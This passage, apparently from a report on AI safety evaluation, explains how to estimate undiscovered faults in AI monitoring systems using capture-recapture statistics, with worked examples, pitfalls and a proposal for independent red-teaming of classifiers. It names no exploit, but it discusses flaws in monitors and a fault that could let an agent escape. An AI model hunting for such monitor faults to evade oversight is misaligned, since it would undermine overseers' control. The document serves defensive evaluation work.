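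If the reviewed monitors caught 80 per cent of the test cases and the unreviewed ones caught 60 per cent, that would be decent evidence that the reviews had worked. Repeating the test after the next model arrived would show whether the improvement had lasted. Engineers would probably share the lessons and apply them to the unreviewed monitors too, so the test would understate the effect of the reviews. The company would have to leave known types of weakness in the unreviewed monitors for a few months, so it should exclude any system where a failure could be serious.

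### Estimating what reviewers miss

A developer can learn something without running a trial. If two teams independently look for faults in the same system, the overlap between their lists can be used to roughly estimate how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Software researchers have applied it to code inspections since the early 1990s.

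Suppose the first team finds 12 faults in a monitoring system and the second finds 10, with 6 faults on both lists. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults.

The second team found 6 of the 12 faults on the first team's list, or half of them. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 10 faults are about half of the total, which makes the total about 20. In general:

estimated total = (first team's faults × second team's faults) ÷ shared faults = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

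About 4 faults probably remain, but the estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. A common correction for small samples gives about 19 faults in total, with a 95 per cent range from the 16 already found to about 25. Even that range holds only if several assumptions are true.

The teams must work independently. If the second team has read the first team's report, or both use the same software and try the same well-known attacks, they will find more of the same faults and the estimate will be too low. In the extreme case, all 10 faults the second team finds are already on the first team's list, the formula gives (12 × 10) ÷ 10 = 12, and the developer concludes that nothing is left to find. METR and Redwood Research worked together at OpenAI, so their findings could not be used for this estimate.

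Dividing up the work causes the opposite error. If one team concentrates on monitoring and the other on agents' permissions, they will find few of the same faults even if both are thorough. With only 2 shared faults the estimate rises to 60, and with none the formula gives no estimate.

The faults must also be about equally easy to find, which is the least realistic assumption. Suppose 5 of the 6 shared faults were obvious enough for any competent team to notice. Without those, the first team found 7 harder faults and the second found 5, with 1 in common. The estimate is then (7 × 5) ÷ 1 = 35 harder faults, or 40 faults including the obvious ones. The estimated number of undiscovered faults rises from 4 to 24. An estimate based on a single shared fault is extremely unreliable, but it shows how a few easy discoveries can make a review look much more complete than it was.

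Two further assumptions cause trouble in practice. The first is that the system stays the same between the reviews. A developer will want to fix the first team's findings immediately, so both teams should examine the same frozen copy. The second is that someone has correctly judged which findings are the same fault. If two of the 6 shared faults turn out to be different problems, the estimate rises from 20 to 30.

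Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested such methods on data from real software inspections. With too few inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and estimates could fall well short of the true number of defects. The researchers recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. That version needs more than the two teams in the example, and evaluators are already scarce.

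With two teams, the estimate is best treated as a warning. A small overlap between teams that searched the same area is a good reason to keep looking. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the search is complete, because the teams may share blind spots, and no formula can count faults that neither team could see. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so 4 remaining faults could be trivial or could include one that lets an agent escape.

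UK AISI and CAISI both attacked Anthropic's classifiers in 2025. If they worked separately on the same version, Anthropic could compare their findings and publish how many flaws each institute found and how many both found, without revealing how to exploit them.
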